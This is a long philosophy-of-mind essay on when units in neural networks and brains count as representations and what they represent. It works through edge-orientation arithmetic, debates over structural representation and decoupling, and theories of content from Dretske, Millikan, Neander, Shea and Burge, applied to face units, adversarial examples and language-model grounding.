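One can recover the angle by adding arrows, one for each unit. Each arrow's length is the unit's output, and its direction is twice the unit's preferred angle. The angle is doubled because a line turned through 180 degrees is the same line, so 0 and 180 degrees must give the same direction. The arrows add up to 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50, to the right and 0.93 − 0.07, or 0.87 using the unrounded outputs, upwards. The combined arrow points at 60 degrees, so the line's angle is half that, 30 degrees.

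No single unit could give this answer. The 0-degree unit also outputs 0.75 for an edge at 150 degrees, and if outputs fall with contrast, it might also do so for a fainter edge nearer to 0 degrees. The group can distinguish these cases. At 150 degrees, the outputs of the 45-degree and 135-degree units swap, so the combined arrow points down instead of up. A fainter edge shortens the arrow without turning it.

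Swapping the outputs of the 0-degree and 90-degree units gives an arrow that goes 0.50 to the left and 0.87 upwards. It points at 120 degrees, so the system treats the edge as 60 degrees. A robot that used this reading to line up its gripper with the edge of a box would be 30 degrees off.

The robot could not find this mistake by checking the four outputs against one another. For a clean edge, the outputs of the 0-degree and 90-degree units have the same total as the other two, and the swap leaves both totals at 1. Silencing the 0-degree unit would be easier to detect, because the totals would then be 0.25 and 1. The robot would need something else to discover the swap, such as a touch sensor that registers when the gripper misses.

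### Finding a bend

Suppose a second group of four units covers a neighbouring patch, where the same outline runs at 75 degrees. Its arrow has 0.87 to the left and 0.50 upwards. A later stage can find the bend in the outline by comparing the two arrows. Write the rightward and upward parts of the first arrow as x₁ and y₁, and those of the second as x₂ and y₂. Then

x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ = cos(twice the bend) = 0

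x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ = sin(twice the bend) = 1.

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, so the bend is 45 degrees, the difference between 75 and 30.

If the swap affects only the first patch, the readings become 60 and 75, and the bend is 15 degrees. If it affects both patches, the readings become 60 and 15. Both readings are wrong and the bend is in the opposite direction, but its size is still 45 degrees because it depends on the relation between the readings.

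This resembles what the visitor does when she measures two routes on paper and compares them. The later stage has access to the outline only through the two arrows, and it combines them to get an answer that neither group provides alone. The answer is correct only because differences between readings match differences between edges, which is a good reason to call this an operation on stand-ins.

A critic could reply that the stage is just a bend detector built from edge detectors. Image networks contain units that respond to curves, and from the outside this stage would look like one. The visitor can also use her map when she can't see the streets, while the bend stage stops responding as soon as the outline leaves the image. Calling what it does "reasoning" stretches the word, even if it depends on a match as map-reading does.

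### Whether every detector already has structure

Morgan argues that detectors and structural representations do not differ in kind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. The strip is both a detector and structurally similar to what it detects, and the thermostat uses it to control the temperature. Even a detector with only two states has a very simple structure that matches "present" and "absent". An oil warning light distinguishes fewer conditions than a fuel gauge, but Morgan counts both as measuring instruments.

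Morgan also compares the psychologist Randy Gallistel's theory of representation with Dretske's. According to Gallistel, a representation is a structure that matches something in the world, owes the match to causal contact and guides behaviour through that match. Dretske's recruited detector responds to something in the world and guides behaviour because of that response. Morgan concludes that the two theories pick out the same things, because reliable responses produce a match.

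His main example is biological clocks. Most living things have an internal cycle of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps synchronized with the Earth's rotation. Both theories count these clocks as representations. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years has a clock with a 47-hour cycle. This clock no longer tracks anything outside the fish, so it fails both theories' conditions for representation.

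Plants have such clocks too. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight towards the place where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Morgan is willing to call the plant's clock a representation, but not a mental one like a memory or a plan. His view implies that a single edge unit is a structural representation if its response guides behaviour towards edges. But that conclusion is less interesting if the plant's clock is the same kind of representation.

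Nirshberg and Shapiro, who also hold that detecting involves structural similarity, treat the difference between a detector and a map as one of degree. One edge unit would then be a very crude map of orientation, four a better one, and thousands spread across the image better still. Morgan accepts that there are such degrees, but thinks they measure how much a representation can express, not whether something is a representation.

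The number of distinctions a group of detectors makes is a poor measure of how map-like it is. A thousand edge units could each trigger its own fixed movement, with nothing comparing their outputs. The four units feeding a bend calculation would be more like the visitor's map, even though they distinguish far fewer angles.

### Whether the system uses the relations

In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga argues that critics and defenders use different definitions of structural representation. The critics' definition requires only that a system use states that happen to match the world in structure. A stricter definition also requires the system to use the relations between those states.

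He gives the example of a cell in a cricket's ear that turns on when it detects a bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and someone injects a substance that raises this to 100 times. The relation between "on" and "off" has changed, but the cricket escapes from bats just as well, as long as each state still occurs at the right time. The cricket uses the states, not the relation between them. The same is true of a light-sensitive cell whose firing rate rises with brightness, if we can explain everything it does with a list of its firing rates, the brightness that goes with each rate and the effects each rate has.

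Artiga's test is to weaken the match between the relations while leaving each state paired with its own condition. If the system then does worse, that is evidence it was using the relations. Suppose we scramble the readings from the two patches so that each angle still has its own reading, but 30 degrees now produces the reading for 10 degrees, and 75 degrees produces the reading for 80. A system with a fixed movement for each reading could work as before once someone updated its list of movements. The bend stage would calculate a bend of 70 degrees instead of 45, so it passes the test, unlike a single edge unit with one fixed effect.

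The best-known map in the brain may fail the test. In the primary visual cortex, cells that sit close together respond to nearby parts of the view. This layout may exist only because cells with nearby receptive fields need many connections, and short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would make no difference to what the animal sees. The layout would then not be a structural representation, although other relations among the same cells might be.

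Artiga describes progressively stricter definitions, each with an example that meets it:

| Requirement added at each step | Artiga's example | Edge units |
|---|---|---|
| Use states that match the world in structure | The cricket's ear cell | One unit is enough |
| Use the relations between the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | Two groups feeding the bend stage |
| Contain a part that responds to those relations | Cells that respond when other cells fire in step | Two groups feeding the bend stage |
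| Carry out various mathematical operations on the states | An insect comparing a remembered view with the present one | Arguably the same, since the stage multiplies, adds and subtracts |
| Do this offline, without current input driving it | A rat's place cells before a run | Not in this example |

The bee qualifies at the second step because its learning works best when the strength of the link matches a lasting connection in the world. If a child paints a garden's flowers pink, bees that learn to look for pink will go hungry when the paint disappears. The cells at the third step come from a disputed theory of how the brain tracks which properties belong to the same object. On that theory, a cell for yellow and a cell for round fire in sync when one object is both yellow and round, and other cells respond to the timing.

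### Facchin's smoke detector

Facchin argues that every detector that guides behaviour has a structural match that the system exploits, because the order of its states in time always matters. Each detector has to change when its target changes. If a room goes from cold to warm, the strip in the thermostat has to go from its cold state to its warm state at the same time, or the heating will switch wrongly. Facchin accepts that the thermostat may not use the relations between the lengths of its strip. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already argued that any set of lengths would do if each one switched the heating correctly.

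He then looks for detectors that meet the other conditions. One of his examples is an imaginary smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce a heavy toxic smoke that stays near the floor. The alarm cannot sense the heavy smoke, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge. The alarm circuit charges the capacitor while a fire burns, and the stored charge keeps the alarm ringing after the fire goes out. A longer fire leaves more charge and more heavy smoke, so the charge falls roughly in step with smoke that has never touched the device. To catch false alarms, a timer cuts off the bell if a heat sensor detects no heat within a set time.

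The capacitor meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions as Facchin interprets them. But it works like a battery, and we can understand the device completely without saying that the capacitor represents smoke. Facchin concludes that the conditions are not enough to make something a representation. If he is right, showing that a group of edge units meets them would not settle whether the group represents edges.

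This is also a problem for the memory camera. Its stored value seemed to stand in for a person because it tracked whether the person was probably still there, and the capacitor's charge does much the same for smoke. One difference is that the camera combines its stored value with a voice to determine where to turn, whereas the charge only keeps the bell ringing.

Defenders of structural representation could reply in several ways. They could look for a fifth condition that maps meet and capacitors don't, although nobody has an obvious candidate. They could say that the four conditions are rough headings, and that the match a rat uses to plan a route is a much stronger kind of match than keeping time. Or they could accept that a few elaborate detectors are representations. Facchin's examples have parts that an ordinary detector lacks, so accepting them would not mean accepting every neuron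 that fires at a stimulus, and a lone edge unit would still not count as a representation.

The second reply is the most promising, and Artiga's stricter definitions supply some of the detail it lacks. They require a component that responds to relations between states. The capacitor in the smoke alarm fails this requirement because no part of the alarm compares one level of charge with another. The bend stage does have a component that responds to such relations. Facchin's example therefore counts much more against a loose reading of "exploits the similarity" than against the strict one.

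Facchin has since changed his mind about detectors, and in *Neural Representations Unobserved* he argues that no detector can both guide behavior through its match with what it detects and be decoupled from it. Suppose a cell fires whenever you see a friend, and fires again ten minutes later when you only think of her. The second firing breaks the match in time, because she didn't appear then. If your success depended on that match, breaking it should do harm, but thinking about absent people is useful. So the match in time can't be what guides you when the cell fires in her absence.

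Facchin also argues that a single cell's response has no obvious parts that could match the parts of an edge. At best, the response is one part of a larger vehicle, as one dot is part of a map. This supports looking at groups, although he denies that anyone has observed structural representations in the brain at any scale. His argument about timing does not apply to the two patches. The bend calculation depends on differences in angle, which could match those in a remembered outline no matter when it is remembered.

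### Whether structure makes the difference

Artiga's stricter definitions exclude simple detectors, but he doubts that structure makes the remaining cases representations. Detectors and cognitive maps both depend on a structural match, so if only the maps are clearly representations, the reason is probably something detectors lack, such as a part that responds to relations or the ability to work offline. He presents this as an inference to the best explanation, which could be wrong.

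He also worries that the features in the strictest definition do not naturally go together. A biological clock can run for days without daylight, although it is a simple detector of time. The bend stage, by contrast, performs several operations on relations but stops when the image disappears. A definition that requires all the features might therefore describe an arbitrary collection rather than a real kind of thing that scientists could study.

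The match and the subtraction together explain the bend stage's success, because subtracting one reading from another gives the right answer only if differences between readings match differences between edges. But Artiga is right that finding a match is not enough. Researchers often report that a trained network's activity patterns for similar things lie close together, like neighbouring towns on a map. Artiga replies that they must also show that the network does worse when those relations are disturbed.

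### When a vehicle counts as decoupled

Gładziejewski calls a vehicle weakly decoupled from its target if no causal chain runs from the target to both the vehicle and the part of the system that uses it. The vehicle is strongly decoupled if the target has no causal contact with the system.

A target can be far away without being absent in this sense. A network may process a photograph of someone who died years ago, but a causal chain still runs from the face through the camera and the file to the face unit. A false alarm doesn't count as decoupling either. When the unit fires at a dinner plate, no face is present, but the plate is driving the unit, and the firing doesn't help the system deal with a face somewhere else. If false alarms were enough, requiring decoupling would add nothing to requiring that error be possible.

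Facchin's 2021 paper also counts some silent detectors as decoupled. He describes small robots with sensors on their sides and none in front. A robot pushes whatever cube it runs into until a side sensor picks up another cube, and then it turns away, leaving the two cubes together. While it pushes, none of its sensors is in contact with a cube, so Facchin says decoupled detectors are guiding it. But the sensors are silent because no cube is beside them, as they should be. By the same reasoning, an edge unit would be decoupled whenever it was shown a blank wall.

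Ramsey's toy car shows that a map can be out of contact with its target without working offline. The road never acts on the groove, so in one sense the groove is always decoupled. But Morgan points out that the car cannot use the groove offline, because the rudder follows it only while the car is moving. The car can't try out a bend before reaching it, the way the visitor can try out a route on paper.

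Outside stimulation shows that later stages respond to a state whatever caused it, but not that the system can use the state offline. When an electric current made a patient see an illusory face, no real face caused the activity, so the case seems to fit the definition of decoupling if we take it literally. But a battery connected to a doorbell's wire can also make the bell ring with nobody at the door. If such cases counted, every causal mediator would be decouplable, and the condition would exclude nothing. To show offline use, we need evidence that the system itself produces the state without the target and that doing so helps with some task.

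A system can also generate activity itself without using that activity as a stand-in for something in the world. Facchin describes a robot, built by Inman Harvey and colleagues, that had to follow a moving target. One of its units received its own noisy output as input, and when no target was in view, this activity built up and made the robot spin around to look for one. The behaviour started inside the robot and concerned a target it couldn't detect, but nothing in the noise matched where the target was, so the robot was not using a stand-in for its position.

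The rat's place cells come closer to meeting every requirement. Each of these cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, although they need not be close together in the tissue. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells for places on that path sometimes fire in the order in which the rat will reach them. Artiga describes the suggestion that rats use these sequences to choose the shortest route, which is less well established than the firing itself. If rats do use them this way, they rely on activity they generate themselves before reaching the places, and their choice depends on how well the sequence matches the path.

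There is some evidence that edge cells are active offline too. Morgan cites research in which early visual areas seemed to become active when people only imagined seeing something. People can also work out with their eyes closed whether the strokes of a capital V meet at a sharper angle than those of an L. If cells that respond most strongly to those angles became active during this task, and disturbing them changed the answer, there would be a strong case that they stand in for edges.

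### Networks that run in one direction

In a purely feedforward network with fixed weights, signals pass only from input towards output and no activity carries over from the previous image, so every unit's output depends only on the current image. Such a network cannot keep a face unit active after the face has gone, or use its edge units to simulate a shape it hasn't been shown. If decoupling requires activity that current input isn't driving, the network cannot decouple, however rich the relations among its units are.

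A weaker standard gives a different result. Suppose a post hides the middle of a straight edge, and a unit for the hidden part receives signals from the units on either side. It could respond as if there were an edge at 30 degrees behind the post, although no light from that part reaches the camera. The hidden part doesn't cause the response, but it and the visible parts both depend on how someone made the object, much as the heavy smoke and the capacitor's charge both depend on the fire. If this shared dependence is enough for the capacitor, it should be enough for the unit. A bend stage could even use the response to estimate how the outline turns behind the post, and it would succeed only if the estimate matched the hidden part. The network would then be dealing with a part of the edge that is hidden from the camera, but only while the rest is visible.

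The nearest real case among Facchin's examples is a robot built by Simon Bovet. It has a feedforward network for each sense and for its motors, and each network compares its present state with the state predicted from activity in the other networks. When the robot moves forward, for instance, the prediction for the visual network is that the scene will expand. The differences between predicted and present states drive the motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze by turning towards the side on which it had been touched, and Facchin holds that its detectors met all four conditions. But the robot's networks feed into one another and its movements change their next inputs, while a network that only labels photographs has neither kind of loop.

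Edge cells and edge units can therefore differ on this condition even when they respond identically to edges. The visual cortex also receives signals from later areas, which could activate its edge cells when the eyes are closed, while an edge unit in a feedforward network receives input only from the picture.

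## Deciding which feature the unit stands for

A unit that represents must represent something in particular. Suppose engineers rebuild the memory camera so that the face unit itself stays active after a face has left the view, and later stages use that activity to turn the camera back. We would then have good reason to say that the unit represents something, but that could be a pattern of pixel values, two dots above a line, a face-like shape, a face or a person. Our choice among these determines which of the unit's responses are mistakes.

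| If the unit represents | Silent at a dimly lit face | Silent at a face in profile | Fires at a wall socket | Silent at a person's back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any pixel pattern that makes it fire | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| two dots above a line | miss | correct | correct | correct |
| a face-like shape | miss | miss | correct | correct |
| a face | miss | miss | false alarm | correct |
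| a person | miss | miss | false alarm | miss |

The unit behaves the same way in every row, so counting its firings can't show that the socket is a false alarm. Calling the socket a false alarm already assumes that the unit is for faces or people.

### The chain of causes and the list of causes

Light bounces off a face, passes through a lens and sets the pixel values, which drive the edge units and then the face unit. Every link in this chain is a cause of the face unit's firing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the same point about a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. The reflected light and the image on the retina cause that state too, which raises the question of why the dog should be its content. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

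If we choose whatever correlates best with the unit's output, the unit will stand for pixel values rather than a face. Once training has fixed the weights, the pixel values determine the output exactly, whereas a face in front of the camera sometimes fails to produce a high output. But if the camera turns back to an empty chair, its mistake is about the person, not the pixels. We want the unit's content to be distal, meaning something in the scene rather than in the image, because the behaviour we are trying to understand concerns things in the scene.

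The other problem is deciding which distant causes to include in what the unit represents. If face-like sockets also make the unit fire, "face or face-like socket" fits its firings better than "face" does. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, the unit fired on 90 faces and 45 other pictures. If all 45 were sockets, the longer description would cover every firing, and the unit would have no false alarms. Any false alarm can be reclassified as correct in this way, by adding its cause to what the unit is said to represent. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement.

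Both problems affect edge cells. An edge cell's response could stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or, as Baker and colleagues add, a small element of a texture.

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct responses but not the other way round. Suppose a unit represents faces and fires at sockets by mistake. If faces stopped making it fire, he would say, sockets would stop too, but faces could go on making it fire even if sockets didn't. This test is hard to apply to a network because an engineer could retrain the unit to ignore faces and keep responding to sockets, or the reverse. We would need to know which of these changes matters, which is difficult without already knowing what the unit represents.

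### The frog

The standard example comes from a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They reported that some cells that carry signals out of a frog's eye respond best to a small dark object moving across its field of view. A frog will snap at such an object even if it is a pellet, and can starve among dead flies because the flies don't move.

The frog's cells might represent flies, food, small dark moving things or a dark patch moving across the retina. Evolution might settle which. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) writes that a frog whose detector misfires at shadows or pellets goes hungry, and that over many generations the frogs that tracked flies survived. Fodor objected that this history fits several descriptions equally well. Nearly every small dark moving thing was edible where frogs evolved, so a frog seeking food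 and a frog seeking small dark moving things would have caught the same flies. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises this as a problem of indeterminacy, in which functions don't distinguish between descriptions that pick out the same things.

The theories below try to get more out of a system's history or workings, and they disagree about the frog.

### Recruitment and success

For Dretske, a state represents whatever the system recruited it to indicate. The earlier calculation of how training strengthens the face unit's connection to the label "face" can be extended to separate faces from pale ovals with dark spots. A face that shows such an oval again adds 0.056 to the weight, and a face that doesn't, for which the unit outputs only 2, adds 0.014. An oval that isn't a face, for which the unit outputs 7, subtracts 0.01 × 0.3 × 7, or 0.021. The connection grew because the unit fires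 at faces, even though it also fires at other ovals, so this history favours "face" over "oval". If the only ovals in the training photographs had been faces, the history would favour neither.

The chain of causes is the main difficulty for Dretske, because a pixel pattern contributed to each of those additions as much as a face did. He recognised the problem in his own example of a bacterium that steers by magnetic north. A bar magnet held nearby can send the bacterium into oxygen-rich water, which looks like an error. But one could equally say that its magnetosomes' job is to indicate the local magnetic field, and that they did so correctly.

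Dretske tried to settle which feature a signal stands for by considering animals that detect the same thing in several ways. If an animal recognises a predator by sight or smell, no single pattern of light is present whenever its internal signal occurs, although a predator usually is. The signal might still indicate "this look or that smell", so Dretske added that the animal must be able to keep learning new signs, which leaves no fixed list. The face unit can't meet that condition once training ends, because the list of pixel patterns that make it fire, though enormous, is then fixed.

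On Millikan's account, a state represents whatever had to be true for the parts of the system that use it to succeed in the way that explains why those parts exist. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so the cells represent food and a snap at a pellet is a mistake. The rebuilt memory camera succeeds when it turns back to someone who is still there, so its face unit would represent a person. If the same unit only fed a layer that labels photographs, success would mean producing the right label, and the unit might represent a face.

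The idea that rewiring a unit's output would change what the unit represents is odd but not absurd, since a red light also means different things on a cooker and at a crossing.

However, success can depend on things the system seems unable to detect. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which are attracted to red and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley below, which is why the attraction to red spread. Millikan's rule seems to imply that a kimu's response to the sunrise represents a place free of snorfs, though no kimu could recognise a snorf. Similarly, the camera succeeds only if there is a person in the chair, but the face unit cannot distinguish people from good dummies.

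### What the mechanism responds to

Neander's rule is that a sensory state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's cells respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so she takes the content to be something small, dark and moving. By the same rule, the kimu's state would represent red. The face unit's output rises by 6 for an oval and only 1 for a face, so the best candidate for what it represents is probably an oval with two dark spots, in which case responding to a socket that contained that pattern would not be an error.

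She chooses among the causes in the chain by asking which response is a means to another. Natural selection favoured frogs that responded to patterns on the retina as a way of responding to things in front of them, not the reverse. The content is therefore the thing in front of the frog.

This gives the frog's cells a distal content, but it also makes most of the frog's well-known mistakes count as correct, because a pellet really is small, dark and moving. Neander accepts this, since the frog's visual system works normally when the frog snaps at a pellet, and the harm comes later. Anyone who wants to count the response to the socket as an error will find this hard to accept. Her rule does, however, fit the way physiologists label cells, by testing what makes them respond. Bardon and colleagues' claim that face cells respond to visual properties, and not to faces as a category, is the kind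 of evidence needed to apply it.

### What explains how the task got done

Shea asks why a system came to do its task reliably. For him, a state represents the condition whose relation to that state explains this success. In the camera's case that condition is the presence of people, so the content is distal. An explanation in terms of pixels would say that certain patterns made the unit fire and that turning back after those patterns led to success. Unlike the explanation in terms of people, it would leave the success a mystery unless we added that the patterns came from people's faces.

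As Landau and Keren point out, Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, so his rule applies to artificial systems with little change. The main difficulty is that the answer depends on what we take the task to be. If the camera's task is to face whoever is speaking, the unit probably represents a person. But if the network's task is only to put the expected labels on photographs, we may be able to explain its success without mentioning anything outside the photographs. Similar candidate contents can also explain success about equally well, as "face" and "person seen from the front" do here. Shea accepts that the contents of simple systems may be somewhat indeterminate.

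### Constancy, and how to test for it

Burge objects to theories that derive accuracy from usefulness. For example, an animal that bolts at every rustle may live longer than one that waits to be sure, even though most of its alarms are false. Burge looks at constancy instead. If the face unit gives the same output when a face moves from sunlight into shade, but a different output when something else replaces the face, that is a reason to say it represents the face and not the light.

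Testing this properly takes two comparisons, as the edge filter from the first section shows. The light a surface sends to the camera is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. For example, a dark surface might reflect 40 per cent of the light and a pale one beside it 80 per cent.

| Scene | Brightness, left and right | Filter's output | Output divided by average brightness |
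|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and pale surfaces, light of 100 | 40 and 80 | 120 | 2 |
| The same surfaces, light of 50 | 20 and 40 | 60 | 2 |
| One pale surface, left half in shadow | 40 and 80 | 120 | 2 |

The plain filter's output halves when the light halves, although the surfaces have not changed. Dividing by the average brightness of the patch removes that effect, but the unit still outputs 2 both for a boundary between two surfaces and for a shadow on a single surface. Someone who varied only the light would not discover this and might conclude that the unit represents the boundary. The boundary and the shadow produce the same pixel values, so a unit that receives input only from this patch cannot distinguish them. It would need information from the surroundings, such as whether the change in brightness continues across neighbouring objects.

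A researcher should vary the image while holding the distal feature fixed, and also vary the distal feature while holding the image nearly fixed. A face unit could be tested with one head rendered under lamps on the left, on the right and below, and then with masks and electrical sockets whose images are closer, pixel by pixel, to the original image of the head than some of the relit ones are. In 2012 Shay Ohayon, Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao did something like the lighting half of this test on real cells, by showing monkeys face-like collages whose regions varied randomly in brightness. About half of the face cells responded strongly or hardly at all depending on relative brightness, such as whether the nose was brighter than an eye. Many of these relations stay the same when the lighting changes, so a cell that depends on them can respond fairly steadily to a face in different light.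 But that doesn't show that the cell would respond differently to a face and a mask with the same relations.

Constancy therefore helps more with the chain of causes than with the list. It can rule out the pixel pattern, but it may not distinguish a face from a good mask, because both can look stable under changing light. Burge also uses the creature's normal environment and what it does there to narrow down the content, which brings back some of the history he wanted to give a smaller role.

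### The training objective

For trained networks, Poldrack offers a simpler answer. He uses the case of an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, published in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "panda" with a probability of 57.7 per cent. They changed each pixel by about one step on a 256-step scale, in the direction that most increased the network's error. People see no difference, but the network labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3 per cent.

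When the network labels an altered picture of a panda "gibbon", it may have made a mistake, or its "gibbon" state may just mean "gibbon, or a picture altered in this way". Poldrack replies that we know exactly what the network was trained to do, which was to minimise classification error on pictures of objects. By that standard, labelling the panda a gibbon is an error.

A common training objective gives each picture a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The original photograph has a penalty of −ln 0.577, or 0.55. After the alteration, "panda" has a probability of at most 0.7 per cent, so the penalty is at least 4.96.

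But the penalty is high only because someone has labelled the altered picture "panda". The picture wasn't in the training collection, and we chose the label because we know which animal was in front of the camera. That is sensible, but the distal part of the answer then comes from our knowledge of the scene and not from the formula. A formula that compares one label with another doesn't distinguish "gibbon" from "picture that annotators would label 'gibbon'", and a photograph of a convincing toy gibbon may fit only the longer description. Some researchers have also defended the proximal reading. *Deep Nets* (2018), for example, interprets a network's weights as a dictionary of templates for image patterns. Poldrack could appeal to what the engineers wanted, but that would bring him closer to the philosopher Frances Egan's view that researchers choose the content.

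The objective is even less help with a hidden unit, meaning one between the input and the output. Suppose the training photographs include sockets, and the network calculates its score for "face" as

face unit − 7 × socket unit.

For a face, the face unit outputs 8 and the socket unit 0, so the score is 8. For a socket, they output 7 and 1, so the score is 0 and the network correctly does not apply the label. The face unit fired at a socket, but the objective counts no error because a later stage cancelled the effect. The firing could be a false alarm that the network corrected, or a correct signal of a face-like shape that the network combined with other evidence, and the penalties are the same either way. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise holds that a unit's content remains "highly under-determined" even when the unit correlates with a definite feature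 of reality.

Poldrack's answer works for the output label if people have already decided what the label should be. For the face unit, it is at most a starting point, because we would still have to trace what the unit contributes to getting labels right, which is close to following Shea's rule.

### Textures and invisible patterns

Objects in photographs usually have both their normal shape and their normal texture, so a network can learn to label photographs well from either. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two animals, they chose the one matching the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22 per cent of the time. Training the same network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless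 for labelling, raised this to 81 per cent.

A similar network's "elephant" unit might therefore have stood for wrinkled grey skin, even though it was trained on images labelled "elephant". This shows how easily people assume that a network has learned the feature they would use. It isn't evidence that the unit represents pixels rather than something in the world, because an elephant's skin is as much a distal feature as its outline.

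Later work made the finding less general. In 2020 Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found that the way researchers cropped and distorted training pictures affected the preference for texture much more than the type of network did. They could also read shape from the hidden layers of networks that classified by texture, so those networks still held information about shape. By 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters was choosing shape 87 per cent of the time. Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original test in 2025 because it forces a choice between conflicting clues. They suppressed one kind of clue at a time and concluded that even the older type of network relies mostly on local shape, such as short stretches of outline, and not on texture. If they are right, a unit that seems to detect faces could plausibly stand for something like "two dots above a line"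 instead.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued, also in 2019, that networks use patterns people can't see. They made slight changes to small training pictures until an existing network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, about nine in ten of the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63 per cent of unaltered test pictures, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories. The changes must therefore have included patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs.

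The label "gibbon" is still wrong for the panda image, but a hidden unit that helped produce that label may have responded correctly to a faint pattern that usually accompanies gibbons. Whether the unit misrepresented anything depends on whether it stood for the pattern or the animal.

Some adversarial examples do seem to be plain faults. In a 2019 reply to Ilyas's group, Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fooled a network, but training a new network on them did not help it classify ordinary pictures. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the seemingly invisible patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. That suggests the patterns matter in large part because networks are trained to label pictures. People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues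 asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a 256-step scale.

### Learning histories that reach the world

The wider history of a network's training might connect its states to the world even if the formula for the penalty doesn't. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) proposes two conditions for such a connection, drawn from Millikan, Neander and Shea. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

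They apply this to edge cells first. Natural selection favoured these cells because they carry information about edges in the world, so a cell that fires where there is no edge misrepresents. Their example is the Kanizsa illusion, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle whose sides cross blank paper. The example also rules out one kind of proximal content, because the image has no edge there either. A painted doorway on a flat wall would separate the readings better, because the image contains an edge but the wall has no opening.

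Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with language models, which learn from text alone. They argue that such a model is connected to the world through the people who wrote the text, much as most of us can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. It is harder to establish that the model's internal states have the function of tracking the world, because predicting the next word is a task within language. They find this function most clearly in the later stage of training, where people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If people prefer true answers, training selects internal states for tracking how things are. More tentatively, they think prediction alone can give states this function in limited domains. A network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed states that encode the position on the board,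 and when researchers altered those states to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to match the new position.

A network trained on images doesn't automatically represent the world better than one trained on text. CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions, is causally linked to real scenes through people's cameras. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it has the right functions, because its training rewarded only the matching. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, they write that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space. They are more hopeful about robots whose training connects what they see to whether their actions succeed. Without such training, a robot arm that carries out a language model's instructions doesn't help the model represent the world.

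The line between human judgements that pass on a standard from the world and those that only set a matching task is less clear than the paper suggests. Training rewarded the network that labels faces for matching pictures with words, much as it did CLIP. If the network's labels carry a standard from outside the picture because annotators wrote "face" when they saw that the camera had been pointing at one, then so do CLIP's captions, which also came from people describing real scenes. In language models, training favours what people believe, which isn't always true. The rebuilt memory camera is a clearer case if its engineers also trained it on whether it ended up facing a person.

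Cojocariu would reject the argument for language models at an earlier step. He says the frog theory became credible because a frog that gets things wrong goes hungry, whereas a language model is connected to the world only through the people who rate it. He describes the difference fairly, but it doesn't show that a standard set by human raters can't produce content. Guide dogs are also trained through human approval, and they still learn about kerbs.

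In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how the internal states of a simple industrial controller differ, since engineers also select them for guiding successful behaviour. The beta cells of the pancreas raise the same doubt. This objection is stronger when the two conditions are used to define representation than when they are used to choose the content of something that already serves as a stand-in. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, a 2023 reply, asks what a connection to the world achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière's edge cells suggest an answer, since a cell could represent or misrepresent an edge without understanding anything.

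An account based on history also has the awkward consequence that two networks with the same weights can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by extraordinary luck, starts out with the same weights as a trained one. They accept that its states would have no content, although it would give identical answers, and they add that even brief further training could begin to give them some. On such an account, no experiment on the finished network could fully settle what the face unit represents. Someone would also have to look at the training data and at what the training rewarded.

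In their blog post they also raise the possibility that the contents of artificial networks are partly or wholly "alien". Training may lead a network to track features that matter for its task but that people have never needed to name. The face unit might stand for a class of surfaces that includes most faces, some sockets and a few clocks, in which case none of the five candidates would be right.

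## Judging whether the attribution explains behaviour

People who say that the face unit represents something usually hope to explain what the network does. But the network's labels already have a complete causal explanation, because anyone with the weights and pixel values can calculate every output. A claim about what the unit represents has to add something to that calculation, such as a prediction that would otherwise be hard to make or an explanation of why the labels are mostly right.

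### Shea's procedure

In 2013, Shea proposed looking at a variety of explanations that use representation and asking what each one needs, instead of starting from a single definition. Poldrack quotes his procedure, which has four steps:

1. Name something about how the system behaves in its environment that needs explaining.
2. Give an explanation that relies partly on attributing representations to the system.
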